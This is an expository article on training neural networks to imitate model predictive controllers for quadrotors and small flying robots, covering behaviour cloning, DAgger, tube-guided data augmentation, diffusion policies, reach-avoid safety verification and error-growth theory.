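# Neural quadrotor controllers that imitate model predictive control, and how their safety is checked

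## The drone, the predictive controller and the network that copies it

A quadrotor is a small aircraft that flies on four upward-facing rotors. It is unstable, so a computer has to correct the rotor speeds many times a second or the aircraft tips over. Model predictive control (MPC) is an established way to choose these corrections. The computer simulates the next second or so of flight, searches for the commands that give the best result within the drone's limits, applies the first of them, and repeats the process from the drone's new state. The search takes processing power that a small drone may not have, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the predictive controller's decisions with a fraction of the computation. A predictive controller can be proved to respect its constraints, including avoiding obstacles, but that proof does not apply to a network that only approximates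 it.

### How a quadrotor moves

Every rotor pushes along the drone's own vertical axis, and none pushes sideways. To fly forward, the drone speeds up its rear rotors, which tips its nose down and points part of the thrust forward. It turns to a new heading using the rotors' air resistance, and Sun, Romero and colleagues note in *A Comparative Study of Nonlinear MPC and Differential-Flatness-Based Control* (2021) that this control is about ten times weaker than control over tilt. A quadrotor has four rotors but six degrees of freedom, three of position and three of rotation, so *Differential Games for Compositional Handling of Competing Control Tasks* (2026) and control engineers generally call it underactuated. The drone must tilt before it can swerve, which delays any dodge around an obstacle. At 5 m/s, it travels half a metre during a tenth of a second of tilting.

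Research on imitation controllers uses two models of this machine, and they treat that delay differently.

The six-state model leaves the delay out. Its state x holds three position coordinates p and three velocities v, and its commands are the pitch angle θ, the roll angle φ and the upward thrust per unit of mass τ. With g for gravity, the velocities change as

dv/dt = (g·tan θ, −g·tan φ, τ − g)

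and the positions change at the rate v. The drone takes on whatever tilt the controller commands, instantly. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, put this model into a benchmark suite with a network that picks one of eight fixed commands, so their simulated drone can flip from a tilt of 0.1 radians one way to 0.1 radians the other in no time at all. The model has a second oddity: sideways acceleration depends on the tilt but not on the thrust, so a drone with its motors off would still accelerate sideways. Near hover, where thrust roughly balances weight, that hardly matters.

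What the model offers in return is linearity. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, treated tan θ and tan φ as the commands in place of the angles themselves, and the equations became

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + c

with constant A, B and c. Linear systems are far easier to prove things about, and later work took the model over. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022), for example, uses it with time steps of 0.1 seconds.

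The twelve-state model adds three numbers for attitude (which way the drone is tilted and facing) and three for its rotation rates ω. Two equations carry the physics:

m·dv/dt = T·b − m·g·e + drag

J·dω/dt = M − ω × (J·ω)

Here m is the mass, J the inertia, T the total thrust, b the direction of the drone's own vertical axis, e the true vertical, and M the torques from the rotors. The first equation is nonlinear because b turns with the drone. The second restores the delay between torque and tilt, since the rotors' torque changes the rotation rate, which then changes the tilt. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a model with these twelve states to compare verification tools. *LiquidMPPI* (2026), which uses the Crazyflie, a very small research quadrotor, has an intermediate model with nine states: position, velocity, and an attitude that approaches the commanded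 tilt with a fixed time constant.

### The problem the expert solves

Write x(t) for the drone's actual state now, z(k) for the state the controller plans to be in k steps ahead, p(k) for the position part of z(k), and u(k) for the planned commands. Given a reference path r(k), with reference commands s(k), the controller looks for the u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

Σ [ (z(k) − r(k))ᵀ Q (z(k) − r(k)) + (u(k) − s(k))ᵀ R (u(k) − s(k)) ] + (z(N) − r(N))ᵀ P (z(N) − r(N))

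where the sum runs from k = 0 to N−1 and the matrices Q, R and P set how much each kind of error counts. The plan must also satisfy these conditions:

- Start: z(0) = x(t).
- Dynamics: z(k+1) = f(z(k), u(k)), where f is one of the two models above.
- Input limits: u(k) lies in the allowed set U, for instance a maximum tilt or a maximum rotor thrust.
- Obstacle: ‖p(k) − c‖ ≥ d, so the drone stays at least d from the obstacle's centre c.
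- Terminal condition: z(N) lies in a set Z where the drone can stay safe indefinitely.

Most of the safety argument depends on the terminal condition. As Schoellig, Müller and colleagues point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Take a drone in the six-state model that may tilt by at most 20 degrees. It can brake at about 3.6 m/s², so from 5 m/s it needs 3.5 metres to stop. If it is flying at that speed straight towards a wall two metres away, it has not yet violated a constraint, but it will crash. A plan that has to end in Z cannot lead to such a state. Hu and colleagues required their planned flights to end at rest at the origin, where the drone can hover. If such a plan exists at one moment, another exists at the next, because the drone can follow the rest of the old plan and then hover.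 This argument is the core of the guarantee that MPC can offer. It assumes that the real drone moves exactly as f predicts, or that the designer has left room for the difference.

Some predictive controllers in use lack some of these parts. The one Sun and colleagues flew has a terminal cost but no terminal set, and no obstacles. In each control cycle, the onboard computer first estimates the drone's state from motion-capture cameras and onboard inertial sensors. The solver then plans one second of flight in 20 intervals of 50 milliseconds, choosing four rotor thrusts for each. It keeps the first four thrusts and discards the rest. A faster inner loop turns those four thrusts into rotor speeds. Ten milliseconds later, a fifth of the way through the first interval, the controller takes a new state estimate and solves the problem again.

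### What the search costs

On the embedded computer in those flights, each solve took 2.7 milliseconds on average, against 0.020 for a conventional controller that does not look ahead. Sun and colleagues concluded that predictive control was impractical on a drone like the Crazyflie. Four solvers tested in *OCP-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking* (2026) were faster, averaging between 0.12 and 0.27 milliseconds in simulation, but their problem had no constraints, and constraints are what make the search slow. In a simulated obstacle course in *Safety Meets Speed* (2025), a predictive controller with safety constraints around the obstacles needed about 1.6 seconds per step, while a network trained to approximate it needed about 0.001 seconds. The case for a network has therefore weakened for plain path-following but is still strong for obstacle avoidance,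 where mistakes do the most harm.

The average solve time also understates the problem, because a drone needs every command on time. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) reports a predictive controller for swinging up a pendulum that averaged 114 milliseconds per solve but once took 733, which limits it to little more than one reliable command a second. The network copy never took longer than 11 milliseconds on the same kind of laptop processor. A predictive controller can also fail to find a solution at all. When Sun and colleagues simulated a drone 30% heavier than the controller's model assumed, the solver failed to converge and the drone crashed in more than a tenth of the flights.

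Obstacles make the search harder because the free space around them is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and convex limits such as a box, any local minimum is also the global minimum, and solvers find it reliably. With a sphere in the way, paths to its left and right are both allowed, but their average goes through the sphere. A solver may settle on the worse side or get stuck.

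Suppose the drone approaches the sphere head-on. The expert steers hard left if the drone is a centimetre left of centre, and hard right if it is a centimetre right of centre. The usual neural networks are continuous functions, so a network that copies the expert cannot reproduce this jump. Somewhere between the two positions, its output must pass through "straight on", towards the sphere.

### The copy

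An imitation controller is a neural network π that takes in the drone's state, or its sensor readings, and puts out a command. To make one, a researcher runs the expert offline on many states x₁, …, xₙ, records the command it chooses for each, and adjusts the network's weights to make

Σ ‖π(xᵢ) − π_MPC(xᵢ)‖²

as small as possible, where π_MPC(xᵢ) is the expert's command in state xᵢ. Hu and colleagues did this with 4,531 pairs, all from states where the expert had found a valid plan, and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. That network has fewer than 1,400 adjustable numbers. Computing a command takes about 1,300 multiplications, the same number every time, with no search and nothing that could fail to converge. Producing the copy has become quick too: *WarpMPC* (2026) describes generating the data for a Crazyflie controller in two minutes and training the network in about a minute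 and a half, on a single graphics processor.

Some of the expert's constraints are easy to enforce on the network. Hu and colleagues clip the network's output to the allowed range, so it can never command too much tilt or thrust. Clipping each command this way can't ensure that the drone avoids a spherical obstacle, because a collision depends on a series of commands and on how the drone responds to them.

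That is why the object to study is the closed loop, meaning the drone and its controller together, where each command changes the state that the next command depends on:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

In a closed loop, errors compound. A slightly wrong command puts the drone in a slightly different place from where the expert would have put it. The training data may hold few examples from there, so the next command may be worse. Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the network reaches when it flies the drone. A common remedy is dataset aggregation, in which the expert labels the states the network actually visits.

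Explicit MPC is easy to confuse with this technique because it also does its optimisation in advance, but it computes the exact solution. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025) defines it as a piecewise affine control law, which means that each region of the state space has its own linear formula plus a constant. The drone looks up its region and applies the formula. This introduces no approximation error, but the number of regions can grow very fast with the number of states and constraints, and for a quadrotor with obstacles the table soon becomes unmanageable. The terms overlap in practice, since the same paper calls its network "learning-based explicit MPC".

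Reinforcement learning produces a network of the same form without an expert to copy. The network improves by trial and error, usually in simulation, to reduce a cost function. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes safety as one of reinforcement learning's weak points, whereas MPC can guarantee its constraints with respect to a particular model. A proof method that uses only the trained network and the dynamics can be applied to networks trained either way.

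The remaining case, *LiquidMPPI*, uses neural networks as part of the drone's dynamics model, in place of f, rather than to copy the controller. The controller still searches for commands during flight, so it still needs the computation for that search. Safety then depends on how well the learned model predicts the real drone's behavior.

### What it means to avoid an obstacle

Safety claims about these networks usually take the form of a reach-avoid property. It needs a starting set X₀, a goal set G, an unsafe set A and a time limit of N steps. The reachable set R(t) contains every state the closed loop can be in at step t, from any start in X₀:

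R(0) = X₀, and R(t+1) = { f(x, π(x)) : x in R(t) }

Hu and colleagues' version of the property holds if R(N) lies entirely inside G and no R(t), from t = 0 to N, overlaps A. Akinwande and colleagues allow different starts to reach the goal at different times, but require the property to hold for every disturbance from a specified set. Exact reachable sets are generally too hard to compute, so proofs rely on outer approximations, which are simpler sets that contain them.

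Now take a drone that has to pass a ball of radius 0.5 metres with its centre at c. If the drone's rotor tips reach 0.2 metres from its own centre, then

A = { x : ‖p − c‖ < 0.7 }

The starting set might be a box of positions ten centimetres wide, with a small range of velocities, and the goal a region two metres beyond the ball. The set A contains every state whose position is too close to the ball, whatever the velocity. The ball's position is either an input to the network or was fixed throughout training, in which case the property doesn't cover a ball anywhere else.

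The formula checks the drone's position only at the time steps. At 5 m/s with 0.1-second steps, the drone travels half a metre between checks. Flying in a straight line, it could cut nearly five centimetres into the forbidden zone between two checks and be outside it at both. A designer can enlarge A to allow for this, or prove the property in continuous time.

The first of three separate questions about an imitation controller is how closely the network matches the expert, usually measured by the average error over test states. This error is a less reliable guide to collisions than it seems. The optimal path around an obstacle often runs along the constraint boundary, so unless the expert kept a margin, a network that flies a centimetre closer to the obstacle violates the constraint. A network that passes the obstacle on the left where the expert would have passed on the right has a large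 error but may still be safe.

Trials can show how well the network flies on average. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a network copy of an MPC designed to withstand disturbances, starting it from 100 random states in simulation. The network broke no constraint, ended near its target every time, and never differed from the MPC by more than the permitted error. This is good evidence about typical starts, but 100 successes out of 100 are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3%. That figure applies only to starts drawn in the same random way.

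The reach-avoid question is whether the drone avoids the obstacle from every permitted start. One collision is enough to show that it doesn't. Showing that it does requires a proof, because X₀ contains infinitely many states and no number of successful flights can cover them all. The proof holds only for the f, the X₀ and the disturbances it assumes. If f is the six-state model, the proof applies to a drone that tilts instantly.

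## How the network is trained

An imitation controller learns from examples that pair a state with the command the expert chose there. Fitting a network to these examples is routine, but deciding which states they should cover is hard, because the network's small errors or a gust of wind can carry the drone into states with no examples nearby. Training methods differ mainly in how they find those states. They also have to handle contradictory expert commands for the same state, which occur often around obstacles.

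### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The expert controller flies the quadrotor, usually in simulation, and its command is recorded in every state the quadrotor reaches. The network is then trained to minimise its squared error in predicting those commands from the states. Training stops when the error on held-out state-command pairs no longer falls.

Pairs from one flight are not independent. A drone that cruises for five seconds and swerves for half a second produces ten times as many cruising pairs as swerving pairs, so the average error mostly reflects cruising. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke and colleagues thinned out repetitive data before training, which cut the dataset from about 1.19 million pairs to 708,000.

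The bigger problem is covariate shift, in which the network reaches states that the expert's flights did not. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation*, give three causes: the simulator's model is wrong, the network makes mistakes, or the real flight includes disturbances absent from the training flights.

The networks learned to fly a seven-second figure-eight from demonstrations (recorded flights of the expert) in calm simulated air. They were then tested in a simulated wind that pushed the drone with a force of 25% to 30% of its weight. A flight counted as a success if the drone never exceeded its limits, such as those on position, speed and tilt. Networks trained by behaviour cloning succeeded in calm air but failed in every windy flight.

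### Dataset aggregation

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects examples from the network's own flights:

1. Train a first network by behaviour cloning.
2. Fly that network.
3. For every state it reaches, compute the command the expert would have given.
4. Add these pairs to the old ones.
5. Retrain the network on everything, and go back to step 2.

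Suppose the network tends to let the quadrotor drift 20 centimetres to the right as it passes an obstacle. The expert never drifts there, so the data for behaviour cloning contain no examples of how to get back. One round of DAgger adds those states to the data, each with the expert's correction. This is why theorems about how errors grow during a flight differ between the two methods.

In some versions, the drone follows the expert's command with probability β at each step and the network's command otherwise. Tagliabue and How got their best results with β = 1 for the first flight and β = 0 after that.

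DAgger has two drawbacks. A half-trained network has to fly the drone, which is harmless in simulation but dangerous with a real drone near an obstacle. The expert also has to solve its optimisation problem for many states, including those the network already handles well.

### Querying the expert only where the network fails

In November 2026, De Baecke and colleagues published a way to reduce the time spent running the expert. Their expert plans how to bring a system to a target in the shortest possible time, and each plan is slow to compute. Their method, self-informed sampling, gives the network a second output that predicts the time-to-go, which is the time the expert's plan would need to reach the target from the current state.

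Along a time-optimal path, the time-to-go falls at each step by the length of the step, here 0.03 seconds. For example, the network's predictions during a test run might be 1.20, 1.17, 1.14 and then 1.35 seconds, and continue to fall from there. The 1.35 should have been 1.11, so an action at or shortly before that point added about a quarter of a second to the flight. An algorithm flags such breaks, ignoring isolated blips, and picks states near the break for the expert to solve. It favours breaks early in the run, since an early mistake affects everything after it. Finding these states requires no expert computation.

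De Baecke and colleagues compared self-informed sampling with DAgger and with a variant that queries the expert where randomly thinned copies of the network disagree. They report that self-informed sampling matched DAgger's performance in about a third of the training time and with less than half the data. From 1,000 random starts in simulation, the network and the expert both reached the target in 91.5% of cases, and each succeeded where the other failed in about another 4%. The network was somewhat slower, with a median time of 1.62 seconds against the expert's 1.35.

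The maximum control rate, calculated from the slowest computation, rose from 1.4 Hz to 1 kHz. The two rates are for different hardware, because the network reaches 1 kHz only with a graphics processor. Without one, it reaches about 95 Hz.

The hardware in this work was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to swing up and balance a pendulum hanging from its end. The system has four states, one command and no obstacles, and the controller ran at 250 Hz. The savings were not tested on a quadrotor. Time-to-go also measures progress rather than safety. A drone could be exactly on schedule while cutting a few centimetres into an obstacle's margin, so obstacle avoidance would probably need a second warning signal.

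### Noise and randomised conditions

Noise injection is another way to get examples of recovery. The simulator adds a random error to each of the expert's commands before carrying it out, but the data set keeps the command without the error. The errors push the drone off course, and the expert's corrections become training examples, without a half-trained network having to fly the drone.

How much noise to add is a matter of judgement. In *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (2025), Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues trained a controller for a robot arm and raised the noise to the highest level at which the expert still reached its target. In simulation, the trained arm settled about 5 millimetres from the target, compared with 0.5 for the expert, and they suspect that the noise partly caused the error. *Sequence Modeling for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Trajectory Optimization with Sampling-based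 Robustness Analysis* (2025) describes a network that plans fast quadrotor flights after training on perturbed examples, and lists the best perturbation size as an unsolved problem. That network also needs retraining whenever the quadrotor's configuration changes.

Domain randomisation changes the simulated world instead of the commands. For each demonstration, the simulator draws a random wind, mass or drag coefficient, and the network learns from the expert's responses. Training minimises the imitation error averaged over the draws. This takes many demonstrations, because each one shows only a few of the possible conditions. Tagliabue and How mention an earlier drone acrobatics project that used 150 demonstrations with a combination of DAgger and domain randomisation. The method is also awkward to use outside a simulator, because someone has to produce the wind. And a network with a low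 average error can still imitate the expert poorly in the worst wind in the range, which is the one most likely to push a drone into an obstacle.

### When the expert contradicts itself

All these methods assume that the expert's command is a good label, but this assumption can fail around obstacles. When a drone flies straight at a ball, the solver picks a side based on its initial guess. The data may therefore contain the same state twice, once labeled "roll left" and once labeled "roll right".

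Suppose the expert rolls 20 degrees to the left in a share h of the samples and 20 degrees to the right in the rest. If the network outputs a roll of a degrees, counting left as positive, its average squared error is

h·(a − 20)² + (1 − h)·(a + 20)²

which is smallest at a = 20·(2h − 1). With an even split, a = 0 and the drone flies straight into the ball. With 70% of the samples on the left, the network rolls 8 degrees to the left. Under the six-state model, a drone that holds this angle at 5 m/s, starting five metres from the ball's centre, moves 0.69 metres sideways before it gets there. If it has to stay 0.7 metres from the centre, it fails by a centimetre. The expert's 20 degrees would have moved it 1.8 metres. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it only makes the average more exact.

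Marquez Julbe and colleagues trained a network on squared error to imitate an expert controlling a robot arm with seven joints. The arm can reach most positions in several ways, so the expert's commands often conflicted. The network reached the target in only 10% of simulated runs and 13% of runs on the real arm.

The simplest remedy is to filter the data. Marquez Julbe and colleagues deleted the 5% of examples in which the expert's plan ended too far from the target. This removes bad solutions, but it doesn't choose between good ones, such as going left or right around the ball. Filtering also discards examples from states that may have few examples to begin with.

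Weighting keeps every example but gives the worse ones less influence. De Baecke and colleagues compare each example's time-to-go with those of its nearest neighbours from other runs. An example much faster than its neighbours gets a weight close to 1, and a much slower one gets a small minimum weight. When they removed the weights, noticeably more runs failed. But the network still learns an average of the examples. If the left-hand examples had a weight of 0.9 and the right-hand ones 0.1, the network in the example above would roll 16 degrees rather than 20. If both routes take equally long, as they do when the ball is directly ahead, the weights are equal and the drone flies straight on. De Baecke and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resolve such ties.

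A generative policy avoids averaging the expert's commands by learning their distribution and drawing one command from it. Marquez Julbe and colleagues used a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, they added noise to the expert's planned commands and the network learned to remove it. In use, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in five steps, producing one of the expert's solutions instead of a blend. It succeeded in 96% of runs in simulation and 93% on the real arm, while the expert succeeded in 93% and 88%. The model did better partly because the expert sometimes failed to converge, and the filter had removed those failures from the training data.

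Diffusion has its own problems:

- Switching: the model may draw "left" at one moment and "right" a few milliseconds later. The researchers had to steer each draw towards the previous command, and without this the arm shook too much to run on hardware.
- Obstacles: with a sphere of 20 centimetres radius in the workspace, the real arm stayed out of it, give or take 2 millimetres, in 81% of runs, against 75% for the squared-error network. Drawing 100 plans and picking one that did not collide raised this to 85%.
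- Computation: the network has 6.6 million adjustable numbers. It took 0.85 milliseconds per command on a desktop graphics processor but 9.8 on the main processor, and small drones carry much weaker computers.
- Data: the two training sets held 34 and 56 million expert predictions.

Random draws also make proofs harder, because the closed-loop equation assumes a single command for each state. Schoellig and colleagues nevertheless describe a shift in recent years from ordinary networks to diffusion models for copying predictive controllers. They add that few such copies have been used on hardware so far.

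### Robust tube MPC

Noise injection and domain randomisation find off-course states by chance. Robust tube MPC works out in advance how far off course the drone can get. In the linear case, the real drone follows

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

where w(t) is an unknown disturbance from a known, bounded set W. The controller plans a path z(t) with commands v(t) as if there were no disturbance. It then sends the drone the command

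u(t) = v(t) + K·(x(t) − z(t))

The second term is the ancillary controller, which steers the drone back towards the plan with a fixed matrix K. Subtracting the plan from the real motion gives an equation for the deviation e = x − z:

e(t+1) = (A + B·K)·e(t) + w(t)

The designer looks for a set E such that, under this equation, a deviation that starts in E stays in E for any disturbance in W. If the drone's deviation starts in E, the drone therefore stays inside a tube, the region z(t) + E around the planned path.

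Suppose, in one dimension, that the ancillary controller halves the deviation at each step and the wind then adds up to 10 centimetres. A deviation of at most 20 centimetres then stays within 20 centimetres, since half of 20 plus 10 is 20. The controller therefore has to plan as if a wall one metre to the side were 80 centimetres away, and it has to reserve some tilt and thrust for the corrections. The drone then stays clear of the wall in any wind that W allows.

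Tagliabue and How relax this scheme in two ways. They estimate E by simulating many disturbed flights and drawing a box around the deviations, so the tube is based on sampling rather than a proof. They also leave out the terminal set and rely on a long planning horizon instead. Their position limits are convex, so they can keep the quadrotor within the walls of a flight space but cannot keep it out of a ball in the middle.

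### Turning the tube into training data

The tube contains the states that a disturbed drone could reach under the expert's control, and those are the states missing from a demonstration in calm air. The ancillary controller supplies a command for each of them. Tagliabue and How's tube-guided data augmentation uses both facts. At each time step of a demonstration, it picks extra states x⁺ inside the tube and labels them with

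u⁺ = v + K·(x⁺ − z)

This takes one small matrix multiplication per label instead of a new optimisation.

The linear model has eight state variables, with three for position, three for velocity and two for tilt. The sparse version samples the centre of each face of the eight-dimensional box, which gives 16 extra states per time step. The dense version samples all 256 corners. One figure-eight flight has 70 time steps, so it gives 1,120 extra examples with the sparse version or 17,920 with the dense version.

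The table shows the results in simulated wind. "Extra cost" is the relative difference in tracking cost between the network and the expert, and the last column gives the number of demonstrations after which the average success rate first reached 100%.

| Training method | Success in wind | Extra cost | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | 22.8% | never |
| DAgger | 97.6% | 13.6% | never |
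| Behaviour cloning with domain randomisation | 98.7% | 6.8% | 15 |
| DAgger with domain randomisation | 99.1% | 6.7% | 20 |
| Behaviour cloning with sparse tube augmentation | 99.9% | 6.2% | 1 |
| DAgger with sparse tube augmentation | 100% | 6.3% | 1 |

The size of the tube matters as well as the number of extra examples. In a control experiment, Tagliabue and How drew the same number of states from a region only 5% as large as the tube's cross-section, and the success rate in wind fell to 54% with behaviour cloning and 83% with DAgger.

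Sparse augmentation took 3.8 seconds to collect its data and train the network. DAgger with domain randomisation took 10.8 seconds to produce a robust network, and dense augmentation took 114 seconds to produce one that flew no better. Sparse augmentation needs only one demonstration flight, which is practical to record on a real drone. This matters more than the seven seconds it saves over DAgger, which make little difference in simulation. On the drone's onboard computer, the network computed each command in 0.03 milliseconds, and the expert took 8.4 milliseconds.

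Tagliabue and How then tested the networks in flight. One network, trained on a single simulated demonstration, steered the drone through a figure-eight at up to 3.4 m/s while three leaf blowers blew across its path. Another was trained on one flight of the real drone around a circle. It then steered the drone around the same circle with a hanging load or a drag board that the drone had not carried in training.

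Further flights compared the controllers under wind of up to 10 m/s, a 250-gram hanging load and a drag board. On a circle with tight position limits, ordinary MPC followed the path more closely than robust tube MPC, with an average horizontal error in calm air of 15 centimetres against 27. But ordinary MPC broke the position limits when the drone carried the load in wind, while robust tube MPC and the network that copied it always stayed within them because they kept a safety margin. A network trained with DAgger and domain randomisation also stayed within the limits and copied the expert about equally well, but it needed 20 demonstrations instead of one. The flights therefore support the claim that the method needs less data, but not that it produces a better controller. Each controller flew only three circles and two figure-eights.

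### The nonlinear case: flips

A linear model that is accurate near hover doesn't work for a drone that is upside down, so for a full flip Tagliabue and How used a nonlinear tube controller that solves two problems. The first is to plan a reference flip that takes close to the shortest possible time while keeping some thrust in reserve. Solving it takes nearly six seconds but is done only once. The second is solved at every time step by a predictive controller, which tracks the reference and replaces K.

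That makes labels expensive, since each extra state would need its own optimisation of about 7 milliseconds. Tagliabue and How instead compute how the optimal command changes when the state changes slightly. Writing x for the demonstrated state, u* for the expert's command there and S for the matrix of these rates of change, ∂u*/∂x, the label for a nearby state is

u⁺ = u* + S·(x⁺ − x)

Computing S takes about 2.3 milliseconds per time step, and every further label is almost free.

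The error of this approximation grows with the square of the distance from the demonstrated state. It also depends on a constant that is hard to estimate for a drone, and Tagliabue and How do not compute it. The formula assumes that the same limits are active at both states, so the label can be wrong if a rotor would hit its maximum thrust at x⁺ but not at x. To limit the effect of these errors, Tagliabue and How use the approximate labels only for a first round of training, then discard them and fine-tune the network on new demonstrations with exact labels.

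Obstacles would make this approximation less accurate, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the jump in the expert's command between passing left and passing right. If the demonstration passes on the left, every extra state in its tube gets a label based on passing left, including states from which the expert would have gone right. This keeps the labels from one demonstration consistent, which avoids the averaging problem. Labels from two demonstrations that pass on opposite sides of the obstacle could still conflict where their tubes overlap.

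In simulations with wind forces of up to 30% of the drone's weight, networks trained with tube augmentation completed the flip every time after one demonstration. Networks trained using DAgger with domain randomisation completed it 97% of the time after 100 demonstrations and 99% after 200. Training with tube augmentation took about 96 seconds for two demonstrations with 25 extra states per time step, while DAgger took 810 seconds for 100 demonstrations and 1,970 seconds for 200.

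Although the 25-state DAgger version could complete the flip, its tracking cost in calm air was almost seven times the expert's after one demonstration and still about twice as high after ten. Fine-tuning could also reduce robustness somewhat. With behaviour cloning and the sparse set of extra states, success in wind fell from 100% to 97% after the second demonstration.

The network flown on the real drone had learned from two demonstrations, with data collection and training taking about 100 seconds in total. The drone turned through 360 degrees in about half a second, and the network computed each command in 0.015 milliseconds, 1/180 of the time that Sun and colleagues had measured for a predictive controller on the same type of computer. The drone completed five out of five flips, then three out of three with a hanging load and three out of three with a drag surface. For the loaded flights,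 the researchers raised the gains of the separate attitude controller that carries out the network's commands, so those results are only partly due to the network. None of the eleven flights involved an obstacle, and even counted as one sample, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24% at 95% confidence.

### An insect-sized robot

In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a 750-milligram robot that flaps four sets of wings 330 times a second. Such a light robot tips over quickly and needs very frequent corrections. Its aerodynamics are also hard to model, and its power wires pull on it unpredictably.

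The training followed the nonlinear procedure. One simulated demonstration, with 100 to 200 extra states per time step, gave between 100,000 and 400,000 training examples. The researchers then discarded these examples and fine-tuned the network on new demonstrations, usually until they had ten in total. The networks that flew best on the real robot were saved after three to six demonstrations, so fine-tuning beyond that did not improve real flight.

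The robot reached 1.97 m/s, more than four times the previous record for flying robots under a gram. In repeated sharp turns, a wind of 1.6 m/s raised its average position error by 58.5%, to 4.6 centimetres, slightly more than the robot's length. It did ten flips in a row in 11 seconds, although the power wires wrapped around its frame twice.

When Hsiao and colleagues cut the control rate from 1,000 to 50 updates a second, the position error grew more than fivefold and the success rate of the sharp turns fell by 60%. Shrinking the network from 128 neurons per layer to eight did less harm. The robot still flew stably, with slightly more than double the error, and the network needed 92 times less computation. A network that small could run on a chip light enough for the robot to carry, but in these flights a computer on the ground did the calculations and motion-capture cameras supplied the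 robot's position and attitude.

The researchers relied on the network only within the states it had learned from. During flight, the system checks whether the robot is still inside the tube. If a tangled wire pulls it out, a conventional controller takes over, stabilises the robot and lands it.

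## What theory says about a copy's mistakes

The proof that a predictive controller respects its constraints depends on the solver finding a valid plan at every step, and the rest of each plan guarantees that the next step has one too. This argument does not cover an imitation controller, even for its first command, because the network solves no optimisation problem and so has no plan to continue. If its command differs from the expert's by one degree of tilt, the drone reaches a slightly different state, and the proof does not show that a valid plan exists from there. Any guarantee for the copy needs a separate argument that limits the effect of its errors over a whole flight.

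### A small error that grows

Take a system with one state x and one command u, where x' is the state at the next step:

x' = 1.1x + u

Without control, the state x moves 10% further from zero at every step. The expert's command is u = −0.6x, which halves the state at each step (x' = 0.5x). Suppose a network trained on states with |x| ≤ 0.018 has learned u = −0.05x instead. Its error is 0.55|x|, which is at most 0.0099 on the training states. If x is a position in metres and an engineer requires errors below 0.01, the network meets this requirement.

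In flight, the copy gives x' = 1.05x, so the state grows by 5% at each step. If the state starts at 0.018, the expert brings it below 0.001 in five steps. Under the copy, it grows to 0.018 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 2.4, after 100 steps.

The error looked small because the expert's commands are tiny near zero. At x = 0.018 the expert commands −0.0108, so the copy is missing 92% of the correction. The copy also leaves the training range on its first step, at 0.0189, and from then on its error is larger than any the engineer measured.

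### Counting mistakes

The classical bounds treat each action as either right or wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in the preprint of their DAgger paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose that a behaviour-cloned network picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. Its expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

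T²·ε

A mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it may put the network in unfamiliar states where it incurs the maximum cost on every remaining step. The extra cost can therefore grow with the square of T. For some tasks it does grow this fast, so no bound that covers all tasks can grow more slowly.

For DAgger, if ε is the error rate in the states that the network itself reaches, the bound becomes

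r·T·ε

where r is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A ten-second flight with 50 commands a second has T = 500. With ε = 0.0001, the cloning bound allows an extra cost of 25, as if the drone spent 25 steps in total failure. With r = 5, the DAgger bound allows 0.25.

The linear bound holds only if the number of training rounds grows roughly in proportion to r·T, and it applies to the best network from those rounds, which may not be the last. The training loss must also be strongly convex, but a neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex in its weights.

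DAgger's bound may be weak for obstacle avoidance because r can be large. Ross and colleagues note that r stays small if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but can be as large as T, in which case the bound is no better than cloning's. When a drone is half a metre from a ball and closing at 5 m/s, no expert can undo a wrong swerve, so r is close to T if a crash counts as failure on every remaining step.

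Continuous commands cause a more basic problem. If the expert tilts the drone by 12 degrees and the network tilts it by 12.01, this definition counts the network's action as a mistake. Such small differences occur almost everywhere, so ε is about 1 and the cloning bound is about T², which is larger than the highest possible cost, T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a well-behaved function to within about 1/n from n exact samples and still never match it exactly.

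### Exponential growth

Simchowitz and colleagues then measured error by size and got a much worse answer. They assume a very forgiving kind of system. If two runs start in states x(1) and y(1) and receive commands u and v, then

‖x(t+1) − y(t+1)‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ·‖x(1) − y(1)‖ + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u(k) − v(k)‖

where the sum runs from k = 1 to t and ρ is less than 1. Old differences fade exponentially. The condition holds both for the system without control and for the system under the expert, and the expert is smooth and deterministic.

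Even so, they constructed a family of such systems in which imitation goes badly wrong. A learner with n demonstrations can get its error on the expert's states down to some small εₙ. But for any training method that returns a simple controller, at least one system in the family makes its extra cost over H steps at least a constant times

1.05^H · εₙ

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the controller is. "Simple" means that the controller is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and has no randomness that varies with the state. For H = 100, the factor is about 130.

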